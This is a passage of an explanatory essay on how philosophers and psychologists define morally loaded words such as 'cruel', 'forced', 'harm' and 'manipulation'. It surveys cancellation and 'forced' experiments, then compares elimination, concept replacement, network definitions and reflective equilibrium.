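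These numbers count against the view that the judgement in "cruel" is an ordinary hint. They don't prove that it is part of the meaning, because people also find it hard to cancel what a word presupposes, as Willemsen and Reuter acknowledge. Willemsen and Reuter also left out words connected with religion and sexual morals, such as "chaste" and "lewd", which supply the best evidence for the opposite view. They didn't test "harmful" or "coercive" either. The nearest word on their list was "manipulative", which scored 6.93 for behaviour.

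Nobody had predicted the gap between positive and negative words. In 2020, Willemsen and Reuter asked another 399 people, who rated the positive words as more intense, which counts against the explanation that the negative words were stronger. Perhaps it is easier to imagine too much honesty being bad than too much cruelty being good. If so, the gap should shrink when the sentence is about a person's character, since honesty is normally a good trait even if it sometimes leads people to say the wrong thing. The gap did not shrink significantly in the 2021 experiment, but people took slightly longer over the positive words, which might mean they were thinking of exceptions.

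A third explanation is that wrongly suggesting that Tom is rude can damage his reputation, while wrongly suggesting that he is friendly does little harm. In one of the 2020 follow-ups, 190 people rated how far they agreed that a speaker who didn't mean the evaluation should not have used the word. They agreed more strongly about negative words (6.9 out of 9) than about positive ones (5.8). Some of the people who accused the speaker of contradicting herself may therefore have meant that she shouldn't have used the word, which makes their ratings harder to interpret.

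*The polarity effect of evaluative language* (Baumgartner, Willemsen and Reuter, 2022) reports the same gap between "good" and "bad". This weakens the test, because "good" is positive by definition if any word is. If people are fairly tolerant of a speaker who calls something good and then takes back the praise, their tolerance about "honest" is only weak evidence that honesty is not good by definition.

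Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, think that positive words have two uses. We can call people friendly to praise them, or only to report that they were as friendly as anyone would expect. "Rude" has no such second use, because we don't expect people to be moderately rude. The group tested this in three experiments:

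- 700 people each rated one sentence, in which the speaker says, for instance, that Tom's act was courageous but that she means this in "a fully neutral way". Positive thick words averaged 4.90, near the middle of the scale, but few people chose the middle. For positive words generally, the most common answers were 1 and 9. Negative thick words scored clearly above the midpoint.
- 340 people said how far an act described by one of these words would depart from what they expect of others. Negative words averaged 1.66 points from "exactly what I expect", and positive ones 0.91.
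- 505 people read about someone who either met or exceeded expectations. In one story, Andrew returns a colleague's "Good morning", or returns it with a smile and wishes him luck with a presentation, and a third man calls this friendly. The odds of choosing "neutral" for how the word was used were 4.6 times higher when expectations were merely met.

The third experiment supports the theory best. In the first, each person saw only one sentence, so the cluster of answers at each end shows that people disagreed with one another, not that any one person uses "courageous" in two ways. The first experiment's participants were all native English speakers, and Willemsen and colleagues warn that other languages and cultures may differ.

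Researchers can also study what people write outside experiments. Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, in *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, found that "truly" and "really" often emphasize the evaluative side of a word. They use this pattern to distinguish "courageous" and "awful" from "narrow", which only describes, and from "sunny", which only has pleasant associations. But a word could appear with "truly" whether its evaluation is part of its meaning or comes from how people use it.

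The group's most recent work tests whether calling an act wrong implies that the speaker disapproves of it. According to Bauer (2026), in *Talk*, Pascale Willemsen and Lucien Baumgartner gave 1,200 people statements such as "Murder is wrong but I don't disapprove of it", and found that people largely accepted them. Soria-Ruiz and Franzén (2023), in *Moral and Moorean Incoherencies*, had found sentences of this general kind largely unacceptable, though less so than "It's raining but I don't think it's raining". If the later result holds up, "conveying a judgement" could mean either implying that an act was bad or implying that the speaker disapproves of it, and the word "cruel" might do only the first.

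### Forced to do wrong

Other experiments study what leads people to apply a word, rather than what they convey by applying it, as the cancellation experiments do. The best known is about a different word, "intentionally". In 2003, the philosopher Joshua Knobe questioned 78 people in a Manhattan park about a company chairman who approves a profitable new programme. Half of them read that the chairman knows the programme will harm the environment and doesn't care. Of these, 82% said that he harmed the environment intentionally. The others read that the programme will help the environment, which he also doesn't care about, and only 23% said that he helped it intentionally. People's moral opinions seemed to affect their answers to a question about the chairman's state of mind.

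Phillips and Knobe (2009), in *Moral Judgments and Intuitions About Freedom*, looked for the same effect with "forced", which is much closer to "coerced". In one story, a captain can save his ship in a storm only by throwing overboard his wife's expensive cargo or, in another version, his wife. In a second story, a hospital requires its doctors to obey the chief of surgery, who orders a doctor to prescribe a drug. The doctor knows that the drug will cure a patient he dislikes in one version and kill a patient he likes in the other. People in a shopping mall in Durham, North Carolina, rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed that the captain or doctor was forced to do what he did.

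| Statement | People | Cargo, or cure | Wife, or death |
|---|---|---|---|
| The captain was forced to do it | 52 | 4.6 | 1.9 |
| The doctor was forced to prescribe the drug | 56 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| The doctor didn't really have the option of not prescribing it | 60 | 5.5 | 2.9 |

These answers fit Wertheimer's account of coercion, in which whether people have a reasonable alternative depends partly on what someone demands of them. Phillips and Knobe suggest that we call people forced when their other options seem closed, and that an option seems more open if taking it would be right than if it would be wrong. Letting a ship sink to save some cargo isn't worth considering, but letting it sink to avoid drowning one's wife is.

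The versions probably differ in major ways besides the moral one, although Phillips and Knobe say they don't. Hospital rules that require obedience presumably don't cover orders to kill, so the doctor in the second version may in fact have been freer to refuse. A captain may also care far more about his wife than about her cargo, and a purely descriptive definition of "forced" could take account of how much he would lose with each option. The experiments don't separate these differences from the wrongness of the act.

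A better test keeps the event the same and changes the question. In *The paradox of moral focus*, Young and Phillips (2011) had the captain order a sailor to throw cargo or passengers overboard. They asked some people whether the captain forced the sailor, and others whether the sailor was forced. When passengers drowned, people were readier to say that the captain forced the sailor than that the sailor was forced, although it seems that neither can be true without the other. When only cargo was lost, the difference disappeared. The result was similar for a story about soldiers ordered to torture prisoners, where people gave a rating of 5.54 out of 7 when asked whether the commander forced the soldiers, but 4.53 when asked whether the soldiers were forced.

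In another experiment, all participants rated whether the captain forced the sailor to throw the passengers overboard, but some read a story focused on the captain and others read one focused on the sailor. The ratings were 5.11 for the captain version and 3.96 for the sailor version. Young and Phillips conclude that people want to blame whoever they are thinking about, and adjust their view of the facts to fit. A moral element in the concept of force could explain why drowning passengers affects people's answers, but it is hard to see how it could explain the effect of the narrator's emphasis.

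"Paradox" may be too strong a word for the difference between people's answers about the captain and about the sailor. Young and Phillips asked the same 83 people whether the captain forced the sailor and whether the sailor was forced. The average ratings were 4.84 and 4.16, both slightly above the middle of the scale. Of the 83, 43 gave both questions the same rating, 29 showed the predicted difference and 11 showed the opposite one. Some of the 29 may have taken the first question to be about how hard the captain pushed and the second about whether the sailor could have resisted. Young and Phillips think this unlikely, because people would have to read the two questions differently only when the act was immoral.

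A third explanation is that "forced" may mean roughly that someone had no relevant alternative, and immorality may be one of several things that make an alternative seem relevant. This explanation requires neither a moral concept nor a wish to blame. In *Unifying morality's influence on non-moral judgments*, Phillips, Luguri and Knobe used the harmless version of the captain's story, in which nothing immoral happens. People who wrote a short paragraph about what else the captain could have done thought him less forced than people who only summarized the story. Phillips and colleagues also asked 400 people how relevant it was that the captain could have kept the cargo, or his wife, on board. They admit that analyses of this kind are equivocal, since the same data would fit other accounts of what influences what.

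### Paying people to take part in research

People who have to apply the word "coercion" at work might use it more carefully than visitors to a mall. American regulations require medical researchers to minimize the possibility of coercion, and ethics committees must decide whether paying volunteers is a problem. In "Money, Coercion, and Undue Inducement" (2012), Emily Largent, Alan Wertheimer and colleagues surveyed about 600 committee members and other professionals. 61% agreed that a payment coerces people if it gets them to take part when they otherwise would not have, and 65% agreed that it does if it makes them feel they have no reasonable alternative.

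The first view implies that nearly every employer coerces nearly every employee, because few people would work without pay. Largent and colleagues called the respondents' views expansive and inconsistent. On Wertheimer's own definition, an honest offer of money isn't coercive, because people who decline it are no worse off than they have a right to be.

The professionals did not necessarily misunderstand the word. Garnett's second concept of coercion, being subject to another person's will, covers the man who sold his kidney and could also cover a desperate volunteer. That would support the answers of many of the 65%, but not those of the 61%, since a student who gives blood samples for extra spending money isn't avoiding anything very bad.

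The survey suggests that many people who use "coerced" professionally don't first ask whether anyone has violated a right. That counts against the rights-based definition as a description of usage, though not as a proposal for improving usage. But some respondents may have already disapproved of paying volunteers and agreed to "coerced" because it was the strongest complaint available. We can't tell from the percentages how many did.

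### Perceived harm

Psychologists have had their own version of the dispute about whether "harmful" already means "wrong", which began with acts that seem to hurt nobody. Young and Phillips describe an experiment in which people condemned a case of incest and justified this by citing its harmful effects, although the story said there were none. One explanation is that they were disgusted and invented a reason afterwards.

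Chelsea Schein and Kurt Gray think instead that people really do perceive harm in such cases. Their theory of dyadic morality, set out most fully in 2018, defines harm as an intentional agent causing damage to a vulnerable victim. The more harm people perceive in an act, the more immoral they judge it, provided that it also breaks a norm and arouses negative feelings. Their judgment depends on the harm they perceive, even if nobody really suffers. In earlier experiments, Gray, Schein and Adrian Ward found that people see victims in apparently victimless wrongs even when they have to answer quickly, which suggests that they aren't carefully constructing an excuse.

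Schein and Gray also hold that seeing harm in an act leads people to condemn it, and that condemning an act leads them to see harm in it. Critics object that this makes the theory trivial or circular. If condemning an act is enough to make people see it as harmful, they will see harm in every act they condemn, and the harm they see can't explain why they condemned it.

Schein and Gray can reply that their definition of harm mentions an agent, damage and a victim, but not wrongness. People can rate harm and wrongness separately, so a correlation between the ratings would be an empirical finding. Two things can also cause each other without their definitions being circular. For example, worrying keeps people awake and lying awake makes them worry, but insomnia can be defined without mentioning worry.

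This answers the charge of circularity as long as people understand the questions as Schein and Gray intend. If someone is asked how "harmful" incest is and takes this to mean "how bad", her two ratings will agree because she has in effect answered the same question twice. Bradley's complaint about moralizing applies to questionnaires as well as to philosophers. Asking who was hurt, and how, would be safer. The reply also leaves open whether perceived harm comes before condemnation or after it. To show that perceived harm causes condemnation, experimenters must change how much harm people perceive without changing anything else that might make them condemn the act.

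In "The puzzle of wrongless harms" (2022), Edward Royzman and Samuel Borislow studied harms that people do not judge to be wrong, and argued that these are a problem for dyadic morality and related theories. In everyday life, for example, a woman who leaves her husband may knowingly make him miserable for years, and many people will agree that she hurt him badly but did nothing wrong.

This criticism is hard to reconcile with the previous one, because if "harmful" just meant "wrong" to the people answering, they could not call an act harmful and deny that it was wrong. So although wrongless harms threaten the theory, they also help show that it isn't trivial.

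Schein and Gray can answer that harm makes an act immoral only if the act breaks a norm, and that leaving a husband no longer does. But it is hard to say which norms count. If they are moral norms, then part of the theory is that people judge acts immoral when they think those acts break moral rules, which is close to the circularity its critics complained about. If any social norm counts, this circularity disappears, but Schein and Gray then have to explain why two acts that do similar damage and break equally firm conventions can seem very different morally.

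### In the concept or only in its application?

If moral judgement is part of the ordinary concept of being forced, people who say that the captain was not forced to drown his wife are using the word correctly. A non-moralized definition under which he was forced then covers a case it should exclude. A philosopher could still propose that definition, but only as an improvement on ordinary usage.

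If moral judgement only biases how people use a word, the answers it influences are mistakes, and a philosopher needn't fit her definition to them. Young and Phillips's experiments suggest two ways to recognize such mistakes. She can retell the case from another character's point of view, or compare answers to active and passive versions of the question, and distrust any verdict that changes. Johansson and Risberg need this kind of independent check if they want to set aside some of our judgements about harm.

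On the third explanation, "forced" means having no relevant alternative, and she can define it that way without using any moral terms. Whether the definition is moralized depends on how she decides which alternatives are relevant. If she stipulates a standard, such as counting any option the person would survive, anyone can apply it without making a moral judgement. But applying the definition does require a moral judgement if the relevant alternatives are those the person ought to have considered.

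The evidence about "forced" points to more than one explanation. Changing whom the story was about moved the average by a little over one point on a seven-point scale, which looks like bias. Replacing the cargo with the wife moved it by 2.7 points. The comparison is rough because the two experiments used different people and slightly different stories. Still, a tendency to blame whoever is in focus probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Some of the rest may come from the factual differences between the stories, and some from a real connection between being forced and having no acceptable choice.

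A morally neutral definition may fit the ordinary use of some words but not others. People resist calling something "cruel" without condemning it nearly as strongly as they resist calling something a "couch" without counting it as furniture, so a morally neutral definition of cruelty would probably change the word's ordinary meaning. Some harms are not wrongs, which suggests that a definition of "harm" can leave out wrongness and still fit much of what people say.

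Whether moral judgment is part of the concept of force or only biases how people apply it also matters in court. A juror may have to decide whether a defendant acted under duress before deciding whether to excuse him. If her horror at the crime makes her less willing to say that anyone forced him, she has used her condemnation to reject his excuse. A judge could warn her about this if it is a bias, but a warning won't help if it is part of what "forced" means. The court would then have to ask her something else, such as what the defendant was threatened with and whether he believed the threat.

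## Methods for defining a loaded term

There are at least four methods of dealing with a loaded word. A court uses one of them when it stops asking whether anyone forced the defendant and asks instead who threatened him and with what. The methods are easiest to compare when applied to the same word, and "manipulation" suits this well because philosophers agree about many examples of it but very little else.

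The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018; last revised by Robert Noggle in March 2026) begins with Irving, who has given Tonya reasons to do something but failed to persuade her. He could nag her, exaggerate the advantages, make her feel guilty, make her doubt her own judgement, or let her know he will sulk if she refuses. We could reasonably call any of these manipulation, and we would normally mean it as a criticism.

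The simplest moralized definition of manipulation that Noggle considers is "wrongful influence other than coercion". Few philosophers accept it. Allen Wood argued in 2014 that we would do better to use "manipulation" for objective facts about a situation, which could then give us reasons to condemn it. He had already treated exploitation this way in *Exploitation* (1995), where he defined exploiting people as making use of them by taking advantage of a vulnerability. Exploitation in this sense isn't wrong by definition. Wood's explanation is that we think it is typically wrong because we also believe that treating people this way is shameful, and degrading for them.

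In 2019, Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum proposed a non-moralized definition of manipulation as hidden influence, meaning influence that people aren't conscious of and couldn't easily become conscious of.

### Two checks

Two checks show whether a definition makes the moral question trivial or circular. The *substitution check* is to replace the term with its definition and see whether "Is it ever justified?" is still an open question. The *application check* is to see whether we can tell what the definition covers without first answering that question.

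"Wrongful influence other than coercion" fails both, at least if "wrongful" means wrong all things considered. Wrongful influence is never justified, and we can't tell whether Irving's nagging was wrongful without deciding whether he was justified. (Reading "wrongful" as pro tanto wrong would reopen the question, as it does for harm.)

The definition "hidden influence" lets us identify a case without first deciding whether it is wrong. Suppose a cafeteria manager puts the fruit at eye level so that customers will eat more of it. We can ask customers whether they noticed, and then argue about whether the manager should have done it.

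Marcia Baron's account is harder to classify. In 2003, she described manipulativeness as a vice of excess in how, when and how much we try to influence other people. The opposite vice is not trying enough, as when a host lets a drunk guest drive home. As a definition of manipulation, Baron's account would fail the application check, because we can't recognize an excess of influence without knowing how much is too much. Noggle also doubts that it would separate manipulation from coercion, which can be excessive too.

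A definition can require a moral judgement without being circular. *Manipulative Actions* (Noggle, 1996) defines manipulating people as trying to make their beliefs, desires or emotions fall short of the ideals that govern them. A belief falls short if it is false, and guilt falls short if it doesn't suit the situation. If Tonya is planning something seriously immoral, she ought to feel guilty about it, so Irving may not be manipulating her if he makes her feel guilty. This definition is moralized because we have to judge Tonya's plan to apply it, but we don't have to judge Irving's conduct. We can decide that her guilt would be excessive and still ask whether he was justified in causing it.

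The two judgements can overlap. If Irving wants Tonya to feel guilty about refusing to lend him money, whether guilt is appropriate depends on what she owes him, and that may also decide whether he was entitled to pressure her.

A definition must also fit the concept it defines. "Influencing someone on a Tuesday" passes both checks as a definition of manipulation, but it doesn't capture what manipulation is. "Hidden influence" is much closer, but it leaves out a teenager who nags his parents for a new phone, since nothing about his influence is hidden.

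### Dropping the word

Chalmers (2011) recommends the "method of elimination" in *Verbal Disputes*. The people in a dispute stop using the contested word and look for a remaining disagreement that was part of the original dispute. If they find one, they can argue about that, and otherwise the dispute was probably about the word.

Suppose a surgeon tells patients that an operation has a 90% survival rate but doesn't mention that 10% of patients die, because he knows that more patients will agree to the operation that way. One nurse says he manipulates them and another says he doesn't. If the nurses have to continue the discussion without using "manipulate" or any synonym, they may discover that they disagree about whether patients would choose differently if they heard both figures, which they could investigate, or about whether a surgeon should steer patients towards the choice he thinks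 best. If they agree about all this and everything else they can think of, they disagree only about whether to call what he does "manipulation".

When each side defines a term differently, Chalmers suggests using subscripts to distinguish the definitions. For example, manipulation₁ could mean hidden influence, and manipulation₂ could mean influence by trickery or pressure. A teenager's nagging is manipulation₂ but not manipulation₁. We can then ask which makes a patient's consent invalid and which is worse in a friend. The answers may differ, and Chalmers expects this to be common because he thinks most philosophical terms are associated with several interesting concepts, each suited to a different role.

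Chalmers argues that once people agree about everything else, including how valuable or harmful each kind is, the question of which kind is *really* manipulation is only about usage, even though people often feel it is the main question. He thinks caring about the answer for its own sake would be "fetishistic". He makes an exception when the word itself has consequences, such as when a contract contains it or when calling something "torture" changes how a whole community regards it.

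The method has more trouble with disputes about right and wrong. Suppose a Kantian and a consequentialist disagree about whether an act is right. If they stop using "right", they will say "ought" instead. If they also give up "ought" and all its synonyms, they will have no way to state their disagreement, though it still seems real. Chalmers calls such disputes *bedrock* and accepts that failing to restate them doesn't show they are verbal. He admits he has no conclusive argument against people who deny that any concepts are more basic than others in this way.

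Reaching bedrock can still be useful when the disputed word is loaded. If the nurses end up disagreeing only about whether the surgeon ought to have mentioned the deaths, they have found the moral question that their use of "manipulation" obscured. Neither the method nor a definition can answer that question for them.

A follower of McDowell might object that no other words pick out what manipulative acts have in common, so people who give up the word "manipulative" will no longer see the pattern. But Chalmers needs the restated dispute to capture only part of the original one, and people can repeat the process for the other parts. This is a good reply for a dispute about a single surgeon, but it is less convincing for general claims, such as that manipulation makes consent invalid, because someone who wants to say this about nagging, flattery and misleading statistics all at once needs a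 word that covers them.

Some philosophers doubt that we need such general claims. Noggle reports Anne Barnhill's view that for many practical purposes we should identify the particular feature that made someone complain of manipulation, and ask whether influence with that feature is a problem. Sophie Gibert argued in 2023 that when manipulation is wrong, it is wrong only because it infringes some other right. If so, we could describe the wrong without using the word "manipulation". But then every clear case of wrongful manipulation must infringe a right we have independent reason to believe in, and it isn't obvious which right Irving would infringe by sulking.

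Cohnitz (2020) points out in *Verbal Disputes and Deep Conceptual Disagreements* that if a dispute is correctly diagnosed as verbal, the right thing to do is to declare it over. People who are losing an argument therefore have a motive to call it verbal, so it is worth making them try the method first.

### Replacing the concept

Legislators who want to ban manipulation have to tell people what the ban covers, so they can't just drop the word, but they can design a concept for the purpose. In *Manipulation* (2025), the legal scholar Sunstein gives two examples that show why they might want to. A hotel advertises rooms at "just $200 a night" without mentioning $90 in compulsory fees. An ageing father asks his adult child to visit, adding that he spent years raising the child and may not live much longer. Both may be manipulative, but a sensible law would regulate only the hotel. Sunstein proposes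 a legal right against certain forms of manipulation. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thinks an approximate definition is good enough for this, provided it picks out suitable targets for regulation.

Carnap's explications are the model for replacements of this kind. He wanted the new concept to be similar to the old one, but also exact, fruitful and as simple as the other requirements allowed. The philosopher Richard Brandt applied a similar idea to ethics in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979). He thought ordinary moral words were too vague to be worth analysing, and offered what he called reforming definitions. For example, he proposed calling a desire rational if it would survive repeated, vivid exposure to the relevant facts. Psychologists could in principle test whether a desire meets this definition.

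Sally Haslanger begins an *ameliorative* analysis by asking what we want a concept for. Haslanger wanted a concept of gender that would help people fight injustice, and proposed, roughly, that women are people whom society subordinates because of real or imagined bodily features that it treats as signs of a female role in reproduction. By this definition, a queen whom nobody subordinates may not be a woman, and a just society would have no women, though it would still have females.

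A loaded concept can need different replacements for different purposes. For example, software that tests thousands of versions of a web page and keeps whichever sells most may end up using tricks that nobody intended but that we would call manipulative if a person had chosen them. A concept for blaming people should probably require some intention, or at least carelessness, but one for protecting customers probably shouldn't, since the tricks cost them the same amount either way. When asked why we need a new definition in the American Academy of Sciences and Letters' *Conversation with Academy Member Cass Sunstein* (2026), Sunstein began by mentioning AI, algorithms and social media.

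Sunstein wants to define manipulation before judging it, and denies that "manipulative" is like "cruel" or "generous". *Evaluating Manipulation* (Sunstein, 2025) argues separately that manipulation is wrong because it insults people's dignity and displaces the choices of the people whose lives are at stake. The two checks require this order, but it is hard to keep to. A 2016 essay by Sunstein called influence manipulative to the extent that it doesn't *sufficiently* engage people's capacity for reflection and deliberation. If "sufficiently" means "as much as it should", we have to judge the influence before we can apply the definition. A regulator could avoid this problem by using a definition like "advertises a price that leaves out compulsory charges", but it would cover much less.

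The philosopher P. F. Strawson thought that Carnap's method changed the subject. He compared it to giving a physiology textbook to someone who says, with a sigh, that he wishes he understood the human heart. Similarly, a law about hotel prices won't help a woman who wonders whether her mother manipulates her.

Haslanger argues that we can change what a word covers and still be talking about the same thing, if the new concept does the job that the old one was for. Her example is "parent". Teachers who write to a child's parents need to reach whoever looks after the child, even though they may think that the word means the biological mother and father. If a school decides to count adoptive parents and guardians, it is still talking about parents.

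This reply works when people agree about the term's purpose, as schools mostly do. With "manipulation", as with "coercion", some people want to identify invalid agreements and others want to describe what is bad about certain relationships, so a replacement that serves one purpose may not serve the other. The honest course is then to say so, and perhaps to use a new word. For example, the law about hotels could ban "hidden charges" without mentioning manipulation.

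Replacing a concept can also bring back circularity in a less obvious way. Suppose legislators count hidden charges as manipulation because they think such charges are unfair. Inspectors can apply the definition without any opinion about fairness, so it passes the application check. But if the hotel's owner asks why hidden charges are unfair, the legislators can't reply that the charges are manipulative, since they counted them as manipulation because they thought them unfair.

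### Defining several terms together

Frank Jackson and Philip Pettit think moral words get their meanings from a network of claims. In *Moral Functionalism, Ethical Quasi-Relativism, and the Canberra Plan*, Denis Robinson treats Jackson's version as the main example of the "Canberra Plan" in ethics. Philosophers who follow this plan collect what everybody believes about a subject and look for whatever would make those beliefs true.

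Jackson and Pettit (2023), in *Moral Functionalism*, call the network "folk morality" and divide its claims into three kinds. Input clauses connect non-moral descriptions to moral ones, such as "killing is typically wrong". Internal role clauses connect moral terms to each other, such as "what is best is always permissible". Output clauses connect moral beliefs to behaviour; for example, people who come to believe they ought to stop eating meat tend to become vegetarians. To be right is then to have whatever property fills the place of "right" in the whole network.

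A network with only two terms shows how this works. Suppose that everybody accepts three claims about manipulation and coercion:

1. No influence is both manipulative and coercive.
2. Simply telling people the facts is neither.
3. People tend to resent influence that they believe is manipulative, and they tend to resent influence that they believe is coercive.

To turn these claims into a definition, we replace "manipulative" with the variable *m* and "coercive" with the variable *c* throughout. Call the result T(*m*, *c*). It states that no influence has both *m* and *c*, that simply telling people the facts has neither, and that people tend to resent influence that they believe has *m* and influence that they believe has *c*. The definition of "manipulative" is then:

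An influence *y* is manipulative if and only if there are properties *m* and *c* such that *y* has *m*, and T(*m*, *c*).

The definition of "coercive" is the same except that *y* has *c*. Neither definition contains either of the words we are defining, so defining them together has not made the definitions analytically circular.

These definitions don't distinguish manipulation from coercion. We want *m* to be something like "works by trickery alone" and *c* to be something like "works by threats alone", and these properties satisfy all three claims. But they also satisfy the claims when swapped, because no influence works both by threats alone and by trickery alone, telling people the facts involves neither, and people resent both. A mugging therefore counts as manipulative. By the same reasoning it also counts as coercive, which the first claim was supposed to rule out. If we insist that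 only one pair of properties may fit, then no pair qualifies and nothing is manipulative.

Michael Smith used colours to explain the *permutation problem* in *The Moral Problem* (1994). We can say a great deal about how red, orange and yellow resemble each other, but if we remove all the colour words, what remains may be equally true of a different set of colours in the same arrangement. Smith suspected that moral terms had the same problem, because so many of our most secure beliefs about them only connect them to each other.

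The obvious remedy is to add a claim that treats the two terms differently. Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation, unlike coercion, doesn't interfere with a person's options. With this claim added, threats can no longer take the place of *m*, because a mugger removes his victim's option of keeping both her money and her health. But when Irving threatens to end the friendship, he removes Tonya's option of refusing him and keeping him as a friend, and many people would call that manipulative. Anyone who rejects Raz's claim for this reason needs another claim that distinguishes the two terms.

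Defenders of network definitions can reply that real folk morality contains far more than three claims. Its input and output clauses connect moral words to killing, promising, diet and much else, and swapping "right" and "wrong" would probably make some of these claims false. This reply seems good for "right" and "wrong", but it is weaker for words with closely related meanings, such as "manipulative" and "coercive", because the claims that would separate them are often in dispute.

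Jackson and Pettit consider a different objection. When people argue about whether intentional killing is ever permissible outside self-defence, "permissible" seems to mean the same thing throughout, whoever wins. If the disputed claims helped give the word its meaning, its meaning should depend on the result. Jackson and Pettit don't think that intending to mean what other people mean is enough to fix the meaning, because we can fail to do what we intend. They suggest that the word gets its meaning from the claims of "mature folk morality", the theory people would eventually agree on after removing inconsistencies and attitudes they could no longer defend. The two sides can then mean the same thing now, because they are arguing about what that theory will contain.

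Jackson and Pettit admit that people may never agree on a single morality. There might be several mature moralities that overlap a great deal, in which case some moral disputes would be partly verbal. They think this possibility is a problem for every theory of moral language.

Appealing to a mature morality makes the application check harder to carry out, though. If mature folk morality includes claims about when manipulation is justified, we can't complete the definition of "manipulation" until we know those claims. For now, we can use the parts of the network that nobody disputes, which are enough to classify Iago's treatment of Othello but probably not the surgeon's statistics.

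Smith responded to the permutation problem by giving up on defining moral terms in wholly non-moral ones. *How to Dissolve the Moral Problem* (Suikkanen, 2024) explains that Smith analysed moral judgements in terms of what our fully rational selves would want us to do. Unlike Haslanger, Smith was trying to explain concepts that people already have, and he later said he had approached the question as "a representative member of the folk". His analysis links morality to reason and motivation, but it would be hard to apply to Irving, since we would first need to know what a fully rational Irving would want.

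### Adjusting the definition and the verdicts

All these methods sometimes produce a definition that conflicts with our judgement about a particular case. We can then revise whichever seems less secure, the definition or the judgement, until the two fit together. John Rawls used the name *reflective equilibrium* for the result of revising general principles and particular judgements in this way.

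For example, someone might define manipulation as any influence besides coercion and rational persuasion, and also believe that manipulation is always wrong, whatever the consequences. It follows that any influence that is neither coercion nor rational persuasion is always wrong. Hardly anyone can believe that, so either the definition or the belief has to change.

One method is to start with a definition, such as the popular idea that manipulation *bypasses reason*. If this means that the influence never engages the victim's reasoning, as people imagine subliminal advertising working, then none of Irving's tactics is manipulative. If it means any influence that isn't rational persuasion, it covers far too much, including Cohen's (2025) examples in *An Elusive Concept* of smiling at a clerk and dressing well for a job interview. We could count suitable appeals to emotion as rational, but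 then we need to know which ones are suitable, and that is nearly the question we started with.

Next we might define manipulation as *trickery*, which fits Iago but not nagging, or as *pressure*, which fits nagging but not Iago. "Trickery or pressure" fits both, but it doesn't explain why we have one word for two such different things. In 2025, Noggle proposed that both work by inducing mistakes. Trickery gives people faulty beliefs or feelings, while pressure gets them to act against their own better judgement, as when a tired parent finally buys a nagging child the phone. This is ingenious, but a parent who buys it to get a quiet evening may have judged correctly that the quiet was worth the money, and so made no mistake.

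We also have to revise our moral beliefs. In another version of the story, Tonya is a terrorist who has hidden a bomb in a city, and Irving is an FBI interrogator who manipulates her into revealing where it is. Most people think he is right to do so, which is a good reason to give up the belief that manipulation is always wrong. The view that it is always *pro tanto* wrong can explain this case, since saving the city outweighs the wrong, but it also implies that a footballer who pretends to pass the ball needs an excuse. Baron holds, roughly, that there is a presumption against manipulation, which games and plays can cancel and emergencies can outweigh.

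Shlomo Cohen thinks that no set of conditions covers all manipulation, and that cases count as manipulative by resembling clear examples more or less closely. He counts many harmless acts as manipulation, such as setting one's own alarm clock ten minutes fast, and concludes that manipulation is not even typically bad. Noggle and Cohen have both tried to fit their definitions to their judgements about cases, but they disagree about how to define manipulation and about its morality.

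Brandt objected to defining a term by making our opinions consistent, because if those opinions are prejudices to begin with, we will only end up with more consistent prejudices. For example, a salesman who is sure that his own techniques are acceptable can adjust his definition of manipulation until it excludes all of them, and then find his views consistent.

Rawls's supporters can answer that the salesman has stopped too early. In *wide* reflective equilibrium, as Radoilska explains, people have to weigh their principles and convictions against each other and against rival theories. Rawls also held that to justify a conclusion to others, we have to start from something they accept, and the salesman's customers don't accept that his techniques are harmless. This doesn't guarantee that everyone will reach the same equilibrium, but it makes it harder to reach one just by ignoring people.

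The salesman makes another mistake if he then argues that his techniques are fine because they aren't manipulative. This is circular, because he excluded them from the definition on the grounds that they were fine. Anyone who adjusts a definition to fit a moral verdict needs other evidence for that verdict. Deciding which cases are manipulation before considering which are wrong helps avoid this problem, and Rabenberg takes this approach with harm. However, Bradley's worry about moralizing suggests that people may find it hard to keep the two questions separate.

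Sunstein's approach resembles this method in some ways. He compares defining "manipulation" to interpretation in Ronald Dworkin's sense, finding an account that fits what people already say and do and also shows it in the best light. He adds that his definitions will include something like an account of why manipulation is presumptively wrong. They can do this and still pass both checks. If manipulation partly consists of tricking people, for example, we can see why it is usually wrong, establish that someone did it, and still ask whether he had a good enough reason.

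The table compares the four methods on the three problems that a definition of a loaded word has to avoid.

| Method | Triviality | Circularity | Keeping the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the word | Avoids it, because people ask about the act itself | Avoids it, though the dispute may end at "ought", where people need a moral argument | Good for single cases, but loses general claims and fails where a law or contract contains the word |
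| Replacing the concept | Avoids it if the new concept leaves out wrongness | Avoids it in applying the definition, but not if people cite the definition to support the moral view that shaped it | The weakest point, unless people agree about what the old concept was for |
| Defining terms together | Avoids it unless the network includes "manipulation is never justified" | No term appears in its own definition, but we may have to settle moral disputes before we can apply it to hard cases | Good if the network is rich enough to prevent permutations |
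| Reflective equilibrium | Avoids it if we revise any definition that closes the question | A risk whenever a moral verdict has shaped the definition | Good at first, though many small revisions can add up to a new subject |
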